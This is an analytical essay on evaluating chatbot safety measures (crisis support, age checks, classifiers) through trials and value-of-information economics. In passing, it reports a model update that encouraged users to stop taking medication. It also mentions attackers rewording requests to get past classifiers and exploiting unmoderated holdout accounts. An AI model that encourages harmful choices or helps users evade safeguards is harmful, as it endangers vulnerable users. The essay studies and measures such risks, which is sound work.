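Before starting, the company can run the measure in shadow mode, where software processes real traffic without affecting what users receive. The UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) saw the value of this in a programme that tests AI products with their developers. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes two protections in a tool that drafts clinical notes. One removed invented content in both virtual tests and live conditions. The other, a guardrail against malicious instructions, kept the tool within its intended role in virtual tests but had no significant effect in live conditions, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it. The guardrail could still matter against a rare attacker, but a company would have learned almost nothing from a long trial of it with ordinary users.

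### A rollout in random order

Some measures are hard to give to one user and withhold from the next. With an age check, for example, a teenager in the restricted version may use a classmate's account. The company can instead introduce the check region by region, or business customer by business customer, in an order set by lottery. With 40 regions and ten joining every three months, it has a comparison for nine months. Each month it compares regions that have the check with regions still waiting, so school holidays or a new rival product affect both groups. Companies often stage their launches anyway, and randomising the order adds little cost.

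The analysis has to adjust for calendar time, because more regions have the measure in later months. It assumes that the regions would otherwise have changed in similar ways and that people don't alter their behaviour in anticipation of the measure. Managers can bias the results by giving the measure to the most troubled region first. The comparison ends once the last region has the measure, so the design is poor at detecting harms that take years to build up.

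Assigning a safety measure by region also requires more people, because users in one region tend to resemble each other. The correction for repeated test runs, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, applies here too, with m as the number of people per region. Suppose the 296,000 participants of the crisis study were spread evenly over 40 regions, 7,400 in each, and regional rates typically differed from the 1% average by 0.1 percentage points. Then ρ would be about 0.0001, and the study would provide as much information as one with about 170,000 independent people. Comparing each region with its own past recovers some of the lost precision. A handful of regions is too few, however many people they contain. If Australia had phased in its social media age limit state by state, the evaluators would have had a comparison group, but with only eight states and territories to divide between the groups.

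Besides age checks, the design suits measures that depend on staff, such as human review of flagged conversations, because the company has to train reviewers in stages anyway.

### Users on either side of a threshold

A classifier usually gives each message a score, and the company acts when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a message that scores 0.801 is hardly different from one that scores 0.799, but the company acts only on the first. A sudden jump in later outcomes at 0.80 is therefore probably due to the action. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It requires only the scores and the outcomes, so the company doesn't have to run an experiment.

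In practice, the threshold rarely determines by itself who receives the action, because users also report messages and other systems overrule the classifier. Researchers then estimate the effect by dividing the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the share of people who receive the action. Suppose 0.60% of people just below the threshold for a crisis response receive hospital treatment, compared with 0.57% just above it, while the share who get the response rises from 10% to 70%. For people who get the response only because they are above the threshold, the estimated effect is −0.03 ÷ 0.6, or a fall of 0.05 percentage points.

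Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied the method to 412 million Facebook comments by American adults. Facebook used a classifier to score comments for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold, and above a higher threshold it deleted them and warned the commenter. Near the deletion threshold, people whose comments Facebook deleted later broke the rules less. They also posted less at first, but only the drop in rule-breaking lasted. In threads of 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people. Hiding comments had small effects that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

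The study measured rule-breaking by counting later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. A user who learned to word threats so that the classifier missed them would therefore appear to have stopped breaking the rules. The results also apply only near the thresholds, so they can't show how deletion affects people who post the most violent comments, which score far higher.

The same limit would apply to the crisis study, because people just above the threshold are the least clear cases, and the measure could do nothing for them while helping those in obvious danger. The design also fails if people can control which side of the threshold they fall on, as attackers can when they reword a request until it gets through, or if a second safeguard starts at the same score. It is most useful for classifiers and account bans when users don't know their scores, and for age prediction, where a company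 can compare accounts that its model places just below 18 with those it places just above.

### Before and after, with a comparison service

A new law or an attack in progress sometimes forces a company to switch a measure on everywhere at once. The company can then compare the change in outcomes on its own service with the change on a similar service that didn't add the measure. Suppose the hospital rate among flagged users falls from 1.00% to 0.92% on the company's service and from 1.00% to 0.97% on the other. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05 percentage points.

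That estimate is right only if the chatbot's rate would also have fallen by 0.03 points without the measure. Nobody can observe this, but monthly rates from the previous year or two can show whether the two services' rates used to move together. With a million flagged users a year on each service, chance would typically move the estimate by only about 0.02 points. An unrelated drift of 0.05 points between the services could produce the whole apparent effect or hide a real one of that size, and collecting more data wouldn't help.

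Drift can happen for many reasons, such as the other service improving its crisis response, distressed users switching between the two, or one company retraining its detector and flagging different people. A competitor also has little reason to share its figures, so the company may do better to use another of its own products, or a country where it launches later, as the comparison. This is the weakest of the usable designs, but it may be the only one available for a sweep of account bans against fraudsters. When randomisation isn't feasible, the guidelines for AI trials recommend using the strongest alternative and stating its assumptions clearly.

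### Spillover, blinding and privacy

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' finding about short threads is an example of spillover, because deleting one person's comment changed what others wrote. If the researchers had randomised individual users within a thread, some of the benefit would have reached the comparison group and made deletion look less effective. Researchers can address this by randomising whole units within which people influence each other, such as threads, households, schools or business customers. Spillover between attackers is harder to contain because they trade methods across any such units. A crisis response probably spills over less, though the company should still assign all of one person's accounts to the same treatment or comparison group.

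The people who judge the outcome don't have to know which response a user received, though the user will. Hospital staff who record an injury will seldom know the patient's group, which is another advantage of hospital data over a survey. Some records may not make clear whether an overdose was deliberate. Two assessors who don't know the group can classify these cases separately, and the study can report how often they agree. The outpatient trial also repeated its analysis with a broader definition that included selected injuries and poisonings that doctors hadn't coded as self-harm. This check is useful because a safety measure may encourage people to tell a doctor what really happened, which could increase the number of injuries coded as self-harm.

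Linking records creates a privacy problem because a list of participants in the crisis study is a list of people whom a chatbot flagged as possibly suicidal. The company could ask a broad sample of users for permission in advance, so that being on the list doesn't reveal that someone was flagged. This also avoids asking people to read a consent form during a crisis and keeps the new measure from influencing who agrees. An independent body can then match the names, replace them with codes, and pass on only the group, the dates and the hospital outcome, so the researchers don't need the conversations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for consent that people actively give, with separate choices for different uses of their data, and for a pilot of the linkage procedure.

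The outpatient trial avoided most of this difficulty. According to its protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the health systems identified patients from their own records and randomised them before any contact. They approached only those assigned to an outreach programme and took outcomes from medical, insurance and death records. They could do this because they already held the medical data, which a chatbot company doesn't have and few people would want it to have.

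### Evidence decay

A company may replace its model several times during an 18-month study. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to use. Updates to the model, prompts, data sources or safeguards can all change an AI system, sometimes without a new version number. Hill and colleagues therefore expect evidence to go out of date during normal use.

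They recommend tying NICE's guidance to a specified version, configuration and use. In their example, NICE assesses a triage tool for flagging high-risk patients to a clinician, and someone later reconfigures it to prioritise appointments by itself. The name and underlying model are the same, but the original evidence no longer covers what the tool does.

Guidance of this kind needs triggers for review. Hill and colleagues suggest that five changes should always prompt one: a new purpose, a new population or setting, more autonomy, a major new connection to other systems, or altered safety protections. Warning signs from actual use should also prompt a review. Hill and colleagues also propose a change plan, modelled on one the FDA uses for medical devices, in which the developer states what updates it expects, how it will test them, what standard they must meet and whom it will tell. The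 plan should also cover the combined effect of small updates, since a year of minor monthly changes can amount to a different product.

The triggers are hard to set, since overly strict ones give developers a reason to make changes quietly and overly loose ones let important changes go unreviewed. NICE's history is discouraging, because it often promised to review guidance after a fixed period and rarely did. Hill and colleagues consider version-specific guidance moderately feasible and put mandatory change plans among their longer-term proposals.

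An update can change the safety of an AI service within days. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). If this had happened during a randomised trial, the comparison would have remained fair because both groups would have received the update together. The measured effect would have been an average over the versions in use.

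Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI and list versioned evaluation infrastructure among the emerging solutions. A company won't freeze its main product for 18 months, but it can keep the crisis measure fixed and record which model each user had. With six versions, though, each would have only about 25,000 people per group, and its margin of error would be about 0.17 percentage points, larger than the effect the company hopes to find. Results for a single version could therefore reveal serious harm but not a modest loss of benefit.

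For the crisis-support measure, a reasonable set of rules might look like this.

| Change | What happens to the trial result |
|---|---|
| A new model writes the crisis replies | Reopen it, starting with clinicians' ratings and how users respond |
| The detector flags different people | Reopen it, because the measure now reaches a different group |
| The chatbot opens to children or enters a new country | Treat the measure as untested there |
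| The measure can now alert a relative | Run a new study, because this is a different measure |
| The company removes another safeguard | Reopen it, because the measure may have depended on that safeguard |
| The helpline link gets a new colour | Keep it, but check that people still open the link |
| Far fewer users open the link, for no known reason | Reopen it, even if nobody has changed the system |

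Rechecking a result doesn't always require repeating the whole trial. If clinicians rate the new replies as highly as the old ones and users act on them as often, the company has some grounds for relying on the earlier finding. If either measure gets clearly worse, it should randomise users between the old and new versions. A small permanent holdout group is a poor substitute because holding out one flagged user in 20 would yield only about 10,000 people a year with linked records. That is enough to detect a change in the hospital rate of roughly 0.3 percentage points, but not the 0.1-point change that matters here.

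Human reviewers' behavior can also change while the software stays the same. Participants in MHRA's workshops expected people to check an AI tool's output less carefully as they came to trust it. Nobody measured such a decline, but the reasoning is plausible. The note-drafting tool reached a precision of 0.989 in real use, which leaves a reviewer little to catch. If the crisis measure relies on staff to decide which conversations need action, a trial run in the measure's first months could overstate its later effect. The company could check for a decline by tracking how long reviewers spend on each case, or by mixing in test cases with known answers.

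### Withholding a measure from people in danger

A holdout group seems to leave vulnerable people without help so that a company can collect data. If the crisis measure works as hoped, 148 people in the holdout group will need hospital treatment that the measure would have prevented. Defenders of the study have to accept that figure and explain why the study is still justified.

Their best reply is that nobody knows whether the measure works. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* reported a 29% higher risk of self-harm among patients offered the skills programme than among those given usual care, with a plausible range from 2% to 64%. Over 18 months, 206 of the patients offered the programme harmed themselves, compared with 162 in a usual-care group of almost the same size. The programme taught mindfulness, paced breathing and two other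 techniques from an established therapy, so it would have been easy to assume it was harmless. Care management made no clear difference. If the chatbot's measure raised risk by 29% and the company gave it to everyone, about 2,900 more people a year would need hospital treatment, and the company would have no comparison group to reveal the increase.

The company can also make sure that nobody goes without help by comparing its new measure with its existing response. Everyone flagged in the Koko trial likewise saw the list of crisis services. A trial like this can show that one response is better than another, but not that either is better than nothing.

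Stopping rules limit the damage if the measure is harmful. An independent committee reviews the results at set points and ends the trial if the difference passes a limit fixed in advance. Suppose the measure raised hospital treatment by 29% and the committee first reviewed the results after a quarter of the participants had completed 90 days, between seven and eight months after the start. The expected difference would be 107 cases, or 3.7 times the noise. A rule to stop at three times the noise would have about a 75% chance of catching the harm at that first review. The committee should also read users' complaints, which may reveal problems nobody thought to measure.

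For the crisis-support measure, these replies seem sufficient. They no longer hold once good evidence shows that a measure works, because the uncertainty that justified the trial is gone. They are also weaker when the danger falls on people other than the user, because the future victims of a fraudster in the holdout group can't consent to the study as a flagged user can. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give this as a reason not to randomise content moderation, and add that malicious users could exploit the missing moderation. If one account in 20 had no misuse classifier, someone who opened 50 accounts would have a 92% chance of getting at least one without it.

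The objection to a holdout group is right for measures meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks. A single attack could do more harm than any study could justify, the victims would have had no say, and attacks are so rare that the comparison would almost certainly not show whether the measure works. A company can still randomly assign hired experts to a version with the classifier or one without it, have them attempt harmless substitute tasks in a closed environment, and count how many in each group succeed.

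## Deciding whether the study is worth its cost

The crisis study needs 296,000 people and would take about two years to produce a result. Suppose it costs $20 million. That money could instead pay for helpline staff or another safety measure, so the funder needs to know whether the result is worth that much. Health economists judge this by asking how likely the result is to change a decision, and how much better the new decision would be.

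### The value of certainty

The crisis-support measure costs $10 million a year to run, and the company values each avoided episode of hospital-treated self-harm at $50,000. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the measure prevents 1,000 episodes a year, a net gain of $40 million. It also sees a 40% chance that the measure causes 400 more, a net loss of $30 million. Using the measure now is worth, on average,

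0.6 × $40 million − 0.4 × $30 million = $12 million a year

Dropping it is worth nothing, so the company should use it. But if the company could find out beforehand whether the measure works, it would use a good measure and drop a bad one:

0.6 × $40 million + 0.4 × $0 = $24 million a year

Certainty is therefore worth $12 million a year. Multiplying the 40% chance that using the measure is a mistake by the $30 million the mistake would cost gives the same figure. *How to Ease the Pain*, a guide to developing evidence for diagnostic tests, calls this the expected cost of uncertainty and treats it as an upper limit on what research can be worth.

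The general formula covers any number of options and possible states of the world. Let NB(a, θ) be the net benefit of action a when the unknown facts are θ. The expected value of perfect information is

EVPI = E[maxₐ NB(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)]

where E is the average over everything θ might be. On the left, the decision-maker learns θ and then picks the best action. On the right, they have to pick one action for all cases. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define net benefit as λY − C, where Y is the health gained, C is the cost, and λ is what the decision-maker will pay for one unit of health. A value per person also has to be multiplied by the number of people, present and future, whom the decision affects.

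If the answer stays relevant for three years after it arrives, knowing it for certain is worth $36 million to one provider's users. If five providers run similar chatbots and could all rely on the same answer, that certainty is worth $180 million to their users combined.

The result depends heavily on which decision is still open. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* reports this calculation for U@Uni, a programme encouraging healthy habits among new university students. For the decision whether to develop and run the programme, perfect information was worth £39 per person, or £18.3 million across a year's intake of British students. For the narrower decision whether to roll it out, it was worth £1.71 per person, presumably because the development costs no longer counted and fewer findings could have changed the choice.

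### The value of a real trial

No trial gives certainty. The expected value of sample information is what a particular study adds, given that its data, x, may mislead:

EVSI = Eₓ[maxₐ E(NB(a, θ) | x)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)]

The decision-maker sees the data, updates their beliefs and picks the action that now looks best. The formula averages over all the data the study might produce.

In the crisis trial, the group with the new measure should have about 148 fewer hospital cases than the holdout group if the measure works, and about 59 more if it does harm. Chance would typically move the difference by about 54 cases. Given the company's beliefs and the amounts at stake, its best rule is to keep the measure if the group with it has at least 35 fewer cases. With this rule, the company would wrongly drop a good measure about 1.6% of the time and wrongly keep a bad one about 4.3% of the time. After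 subtracting the average cost of these errors, $0.9 million a year, the trial is worth $11.1 million a year, or about $33 million over three years.

The company would lose much of that value if it kept the measure only when the benefit was statistically significant. Because the trial has 80% power, the company would drop a working measure one time in five. The data would then be worth only $7.2 million a year, or $21.6 million over three years, which barely covers the cost. Significance tests help prevent false claims, which matters if the company wants to publish a claim that the measure works, but they are a poor guide to whether to keep a measure that is already more likely than not to help.

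The method can also set the size of the study. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence* explains how to find the sample size with the largest expected net gain, which is the value of the information minus the money spent and the value lost to delay. Suppose a crisis trial half as large would cost $12 million. Its results would be worth about $27 million over three years to one provider, for a net gain of $15 million, compared with $13 million for the full trial. If five providers used the results, the full trial would be better, with a net gain of about $147 million compared with $125 million. The right size therefore depends on how many providers will use the results, which a statistical power calculation leaves out.

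Some studies have no value by this standard. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) applies the method to companies choosing which AI projects to try. It assigns a run in shadow mode zero value for learning about a project's benefits, because the run reveals only errors. A company may still want to know about errors, but under the paper's method it should state that reason separately. Similarly, a shadow run of the crisis measure could find software faults but couldn't change anyone's estimate of how many injuries the measure prevents.

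### When the study stops paying

The table shows what certainty would be worth if one assumption changed. Each figure is an upper limit on the study's value, which can be compared with its cost of $20 million.

| Assumption | One provider | Five providers |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with an answer that lasts three years | $36 million | $180 million |
| The answer lasts one year | $12 million | $60 million |
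| The measure has a 90% chance of working | $9 million | $45 million |
| Each avoided episode is worth $25,000 | $24 million | $120 million |
| The measure costs nothing to run | $24 million | $120 million |

If a new model makes the result obsolete after a year, the study is no longer worth its cost for one provider, but it is barely worth it for two and still clears the bar for five. The figures for five assume that the measure works about equally well in all five chatbots, which is more plausible if the companies serve similar users and agree on the design.

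These are values to everyone affected, and a company deciding alone would count only the part that reaches its own accounts.

The measure in the last row is free, but it could cause 400 injuries a year, and finding out whether it does would be worth $8 million a year on average. Free measures deserve particular suspicion because nobody has to defend a budget for them, so people rarely ask whether they work.

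### Four possible decisions

The calculation so far treats the launch and the study as separate choices. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework*, combined them in a scheme for NICE, with four possible outcomes:

- **Approval:** everyone eligible can have the treatment.
- **Approval with research:** everyone can have it while a study runs.
- **Only in research:** only people in the study can have it.
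- **Rejection:** nobody gets it.

For a chatbot, approval means switching the measure on for all flagged users. Seven questions lead to one of the four outcomes.

| Question | Answer for the crisis measure |
|---|---|
| Do we expect it to be worth its cost? | Yes, by $12 million a year |
| Would launching it commit large costs that we can't recover? | No, the company pays as it goes |
| Could more research be worthwhile? | Yes, certainty is worth up to $36 million |
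| Can the research happen after approval? | Yes, if the company keeps a holdout group |
| Will time settle other uncertainties? | Partly, as new models replace the current one |
| Is the research worth more than it costs? | Yes, about $33 million compared with $20 million |
| Is approval now worth more than it costs? | No need to ask, given the other answers |

The answers lead to approval with research, so the company should launch the measure for everyone outside the trial and randomise those who agreed to share their hospital records.

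*A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether a treatment looks worthwhile is not enough to decide whether to approve it. A treatment that looks worthwhile may still need to be restricted to research or rejected for now. Approval with research can also be right for a treatment that does not look worthwhile, if only wide use can produce the evidence and the evidence is worth more than the expected loss. An AI example could be a system for banning fraudsters that has to cover a whole service before anyone can tell whether those banned give up or open new accounts.

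### Money that can't be recovered

Large irrecoverable costs are a reason to wait for more evidence. Hospitals that buy a machine for a new treatment can't get the money back if a study later shows that the treatment doesn't work. Claxton and colleagues point out that assessors usually spread such costs over all the patients the machine will ever treat. Spreading the costs makes the cost per patient look small, but it is correct only if nobody changes the decision to use the treatment during the machine's lifetime.

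Suppose the crisis measure needed a review centre costing $55 million that the company couldn't resell, though it could rent enough space for a trial. The measure would still just be worth launching, since a benefit of $12 million a year comes to $60 million over five years. But if the company built the centre now, there would be a 40% chance that the money was wasted, an expected loss of $22 million. If it waited two years for the result, users outside the trial would lose about $20 million in benefit. Waiting would therefore be slightly better, even though the measure looks worthwhile and the company could run the trial either way.

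Most AI safety measures are software that a company can switch off within hours, so irrecoverable losses are a weak reason to delay them. Such losses are a stronger reason when a measure depends on hired staff or contracts, or when every user has to hand over an identity document that can later leak.

### Studies that wide use prevents

Approval can also prevent the study. Claxton and colleagues argue that the manufacturer has little incentive to pay for research once it has its approval, and that doctors are unlikely to consider it ethical to randomise patients when a treatment is available to everyone. NICE also had no credible way to enforce a promise of research, since withdrawing a treatment only because nobody had done the study seemed unfair to patients.

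An AI company can randomise its users after launch much more easily than a health service can randomise its patients. The obstacle is more likely to be public opinion or the law. Once a company has announced that a feature protects suicidal users, switching it off for some of them looks terrible, and it may be illegal if a regulator has made the feature compulsory.

If wide use would rule out the trial, the choice is between launching without evidence and keeping the measure inside the trial for two years. A single provider that held back would lose about $22 million in benefit and pay $20 million for the study, which would produce information worth $33 million, so it should launch without the evidence. Five providers holding back together would lose about $118 million in benefit, but the information would be worth about $167 million, leaving them $28 million ahead after paying for the study.

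If the trial might continue after a launch, approval with research becomes attractive again. For the five providers, it is better than holding back as long as the trial has more than about a one-in-five chance of being completed. That threshold is low, but a vague promise of research with no money or deadline might not meet it.

### The expected cost of a holdout

The holdout group suffers 148 avoidable episodes if the measure works, but is spared about 59 if it does harm. The expected cost to its 148,000 members is therefore

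0.6 × 148 − 0.4 × 59 ≈ 65 extra episodes

At $50,000 each, this comes to about $3.3 million. Not running the measure for these people saves about $1.5 million, which leaves a net cost of $1.8 million. The study is still worthwhile for one provider when this net cost is added to its price.

The trial should also prevent injuries, because it will probably detect harm if the measure causes any. Allowing for the trial's errors, it prevents about 430 episodes on average over three years for one provider, and about 2,150 for five providers. But the people who bear the 65 episodes aren't the ones who benefit later. That may be unfair even if the total is favourable, so the company still needs consent, an active comparison and stopping rules.

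### Invented probabilities

The 60% in the example is a prior, a probability assigned before seeing the study's data. The obvious objection is that the company made this number up, and that using it in a precise formula gives a guess more authority than it deserves.

A company can make better guesses by consulting experts. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing experts who know the subject rather than experts in probability, and asking them about things they might observe directly. For example, a company could ask crisis clinicians how many of 1,000 flagged users they would expect to see in hospital under each response. But the same paper found little empirical evidence for almost any of the choices about how to question experts. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for trials in rare diseases, says nobody can guarantee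 that experts' beliefs are accurate, but considers them the best option when there are no data. It advises researchers to compare those beliefs with the trial's results afterwards.

Defenders of the method can also reply that everyone has a prior, since a company that launches its measure without a study is acting as if it were fairly sure that the measure works. Writing the probability down lets others challenge it, and the exact number often doesn't matter. With the other figures fixed, knowing for certain whether the measure works is worth more than $20 million to one provider whenever the probability that it works is between about 17% and 78%. For five providers, the range is about 3% to 96%.

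This reply is good but incomplete, because the person who supplies the prior may have a stake in the answer. The team that built the measure might sincerely put its chance of working at 90%, and at that figure the study isn't worth buying for one provider, so the team's confidence in its product would count against testing it.

The range of outcomes matters as much as the probability. Harm as severe as that of the outpatient skills programme would mean 2,900 more episodes and a loss of $155 million a year. If the team assigned its remaining 10% probability to harm of that size instead of 400 episodes, certainty would be worth $15.5 million a year, more than in the original example. An outside body should therefore choose both the probabilities and the worst case, or at least publish the result calculated from a sceptic's figures next to the one calculated from the company's.

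### A price on self-harm

Many people will object to valuing an episode of self-harm at $50,000. The figure has to cover the hospital bill and the suffering of the person and their family, and it is the same for a minor injury as for one that nearly killed someone. The company also chooses the figure for harm that other people suffer.

Health services face the same objection and set prices anyway. According to Jackson and colleagues, NICE will pay around £20,000–30,000 for a quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health or the equivalent). *Caveat emptor NICE* criticises how NICE applies this principle but calls it absurd to think that a public service with limited resources can be fair or efficient without it. Money spent on one patient isn't available for another, so refusing to state a price only hides the choice between them. The paper also shows that the price is uncertain,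 since an estimate based on the health service's actual spending put it at about £13,000 or less. If that is right, treatments approved at £30,000 cause other patients to lose more health than the treatments provide.

In the crisis example, the study is worth running across a wide range of prices per episode. Certainty is worth more than $20 million to one provider at any price above about $21,000. Someone who finds $50,000 insultingly low has even more reason to want the study, since at $500,000 certainty would be worth $84 million a year. The price matters more when choosing between safety measures, because a low figure for self-harm could shift money towards preventing fraud, where losses are already measured in dollars.

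Measuring everything in health instead of money still requires putting a dollar value on each episode, though that value becomes less visible. At $50,000 per episode, the measure's $10 million running cost is equivalent to 200 episodes, so the company can describe a working measure as a net gain of 800 episodes avoided.

### Catastrophes nobody can put odds on

The method is weakest for the harms that worry safety researchers most. Suppose a classifier costs $100 million a year and halves the annual chance of an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. Someone who puts that chance at one in 100 will value the classifier at $5 billion a year, while someone who puts it at one in a million will value it at $500,000. They use the same formula and disagree only about the probability of an attack.

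A study can't settle that disagreement, because years without an attack are compatible with both estimates. Certainty might be worth a lot, but any feasible trial that counts attacks is worth almost nothing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that experts disagree about both how a catastrophe would unfold and how likely each step is. A single probability distribution would hide much of this disagreement.

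*Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests that insurance underwriters might get better at estimating some of the quantities involved in possible catastrophes by repeatedly working through detailed stories about them. That seems worth trying, but underwriters normally improve by comparing their estimates with claims, and there are hardly any claims for these events.

A cautious decision-maker can also choose without probabilities, by picking the option whose worst regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. In the crisis example, over three years, using the measure risks a regret of $90 million if it does harm, and dropping it risks $120 million if it works. Buying the study first costs about $20 million in either case, ignoring its delay and errors, so its worst regret is the smallest. *Safety Research and the Allocation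 of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this rule across 13 hypothetical worlds to divide computing power between research, safety and customers when nobody knows how productive safety work will be.

The decision then depends heavily on which worlds are included, as it did before on probabilities. Anyone who adds a world in which the classifier prevents human extinction can justify almost any expense, however far-fetched that world is. A government could instead set a ceiling on risk, which avoids putting a price on catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that fixing one outcome shifts the uncertainty to another, so a fixed level of risk could mean an unpredictable delay. Someone also has to estimate the risk to know whether a company is under the ceiling.

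Defenders of the calculation can still use it to work out what a decision implies. The classifier is worth its cost if the annual chance of the attack is above one in 5,000. A company that rejects it because of its cost is assuming the chance is lower, and others can ask why. The company can also put a value on narrower studies, such as paying skilled testers to try to get past the classifier, because the results could change its decision.

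## Why companies leave the study to others

Knowing for certain whether the crisis-support measure works would be worth up to $36 million to one chatbot's users, and the study costs $20 million. But the company that pays for the study receives only part of that value, while the rest goes to users, their families and hospitals. A company that counts only its own gains may therefore turn down a study worth running.

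### The free-rider argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A result about a common type of safety measure helps every provider that uses one.
2. Once a company publishes the result, it can't stop its rivals from using it.
3. Each company captures only part of the value of the harm avoided.

If all three are true, each company does best when somebody else pays.

Suppose five companies run similar chatbots. Each captures a quarter of the study's value to its own users, through fewer lawsuits, a better reputation and less money wasted on a measure that doesn't work.

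| What the answer is worth | If it lasts three years | If it lasts one year |
|---|---|---|
| To one company | $9 million | $3 million |
| To all five companies | $45 million | $15 million |
| To everyone affected | $180 million | $60 million |

No company would pay the full $20 million to gain $9 million. If the five companies split the cost equally, each would pay $4 million and come out $5 million ahead, but a company that stayed out while the other four paid would keep the whole $9 million. A deal among three companies might hold, because three could split the cost and still come out ahead, and the study would end if any of them withdrew, but every company would still rather be one of the two that pay nothing.

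If the study's findings stay valid for only one year, the five companies would lose money even by sharing its $20 million cost, because together they would gain only $15 million. The study would still be worth up to $60 million to everyone affected. When findings go out of date quickly, companies may therefore gain too little from a study that they could otherwise have funded together.

The one-quarter share is a guess and may be low, because a company would keep everything it saved by dropping a harmful measure. If a measure costs $10 million a year to run and has a 40% chance of being harmful, the company would save an average of $12 million over three years. That is a third of the $36 million, though the company might have to spend much of it on a replacement. The conclusion holds for a wide range of shares. A company would pay for the study alone only if it captured more than 56% of the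 value, while the five companies would gain from splitting the cost if each captured more than 11%.

Even without free riding, the third premise is enough to stop a company of this size from paying for the study alone. If the result applied to one chatbot and no rival could use it, the company would still gain only $9 million from a $20 million study. Free riding also makes it hard for several companies to share the cost.

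### New uses for old drugs

Medicine offers good evidence that companies leave valuable studies undone. In *The Problem of New Uses*, Eisenberg observes that finding new uses for existing drugs ought to be easy, because the manufacturer has already tested the drug and built the factories, and doctors may notice unexpected benefits in their patients. But once other companies sell cheap generics, a manufacturer that proves a new use can't charge extra for its drug, because doctors can prescribe the generics instead.

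*Missing Markets for Innovation* (Budish, Durvasula and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that the FDA approved in 1995. Generic versions arrived in 2002, and in the following years cancer specialists gathered early evidence that the drug might treat or prevent cancer. No company wanted to fund a trial to confirm this. A company could probably have patented the new use, but it would have had to enforce the patent mainly against patients. Academics have since published many studies, mostly observational or small, and nobody yet knows whether metformin works against cancer.

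Budish and colleagues tracked approvals of new uses for drugs that the FDA first approved between 1985 and 2014. In the tenth year before market exclusivity was due to end, about 7% of the drugs gained approval for a new use. That share fell every year afterward, to roughly zero once exclusivity had ended.

Two other findings count against the possibility that companies had run out of good ideas by then. Drugs that had longer exclusivity for reasons unrelated to their promise gained more new uses. Just as exclusivity ended, companies also invested more in pills that combine the old drug with another and receive their own protection. The researchers estimate that between 200 and 800 new uses are missing. They value the loss at $100–400 billion a year, a figure that they call rough and that assumes each use is worth $0.5 billion a year.

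In their model, private investment disappears when a company can neither keep an invention secret nor enforce a right to it. They count instructions, such as a diet or a surgical checklist, among the inventions that are hard to protect. A rule for how a chatbot should respond to distressed users is a similar instruction. A drug company has some years of exclusivity in which to profit from a new use for a drug, but a chatbot company would have none.

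In medicine, regulators can also protect trial data without a patent. Syed argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that a revised form of regulatory exclusivity would be enough to reward clinical testing. Such rules can stop a rival from relying on another company's data to get its own product approved. They would do little to protect a crisis response, because a rival doesn't need approval to copy one.

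AI companies have less incentive to pay for safety studies than drug companies have to pay for trials, because a successful safety study may bring in no revenue, whereas a successful drug trial opens a new market. But an AI company can randomise its own users, so many of its studies would cost far less than a drug trial.

### Companies and governments that might pay

A dominant company could find it worthwhile to pay for the study alone. The study needs 296,000 people regardless of how many users the chatbot has, but the value of the answer grows with the number of users. If it captured the same share of that value, a company with more than about 111 million users would gain over $20 million. It would also finish enrolling people in about eight months instead of 18, so the product would change less during the study. The largest chatbots have more users than the 111 million required, so if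 their owners don't run such studies, free riding can't be the only reason.

A smaller company might pay for the study if it could advertise the result. Budish and colleagues describe a Japanese rice cooker whose maker has kept its control technology secret since the 1980s, because taking the cooker apart destroys the crucial component. An AI company could similarly keep a classifier secret by running it on its own servers, while publishing how well it works.

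The crisis study would have to earn the company $11 million on top of the $9 million. Since the chance of good news is only 60%, good news would have to bring in about $18 million. If each new user brought $30 of profit over three years, the company would need about 610,000 of them, or just over 1% of its current users. That seems possible, particularly if schools and employers choose chatbots for many people. But advertising the result would also reveal that about 9,000 flagged users a year still end up in hospital.

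Governments have a stronger reason to pay than companies do, because they can count the full benefit to their residents. But they can still free ride on one another. If ten countries had equal shares of the five chatbots' users, the answer would be worth $18 million to each, and each would do better to wait for another to pay. A country with more than 11% of the users would gain by paying alone.

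Differences between countries reduce governments' temptation to rely on others' studies. A result from a country with good crisis services might not apply where a helpline has nowhere to send people, so a government may need its own study. Australia is paying to evaluate its social media age limit because it needs the findings for its own legal review, even though other governments can read them for free.

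### The wish not to know

A company may be a free rider that wants to know whether its safety measures reduce harm but would like someone else to pay for the study, or it may prefer that nobody finds out. A bad result could lead to lawsuits, force the company to redesign its product and give critics a number to quote. The company loses little by saying nothing, especially if no competitor has published a result either.

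In the example, the answer is worth $9 million to the company and has a 40% chance of being bad. If a bad answer would cost the company more than $22.5 million in legal claims and lost trade, the company would be better off without the study, even if it were free. Outsiders could partly test whether a company is avoiding a study for this reason by offering to pay for it. A free rider would accept, while a company that didn't want to know the answer would look for a reason to refuse. A refusal wouldn't prove that the company was avoiding the answer, since it might have real concerns about privacy or trade secrets.

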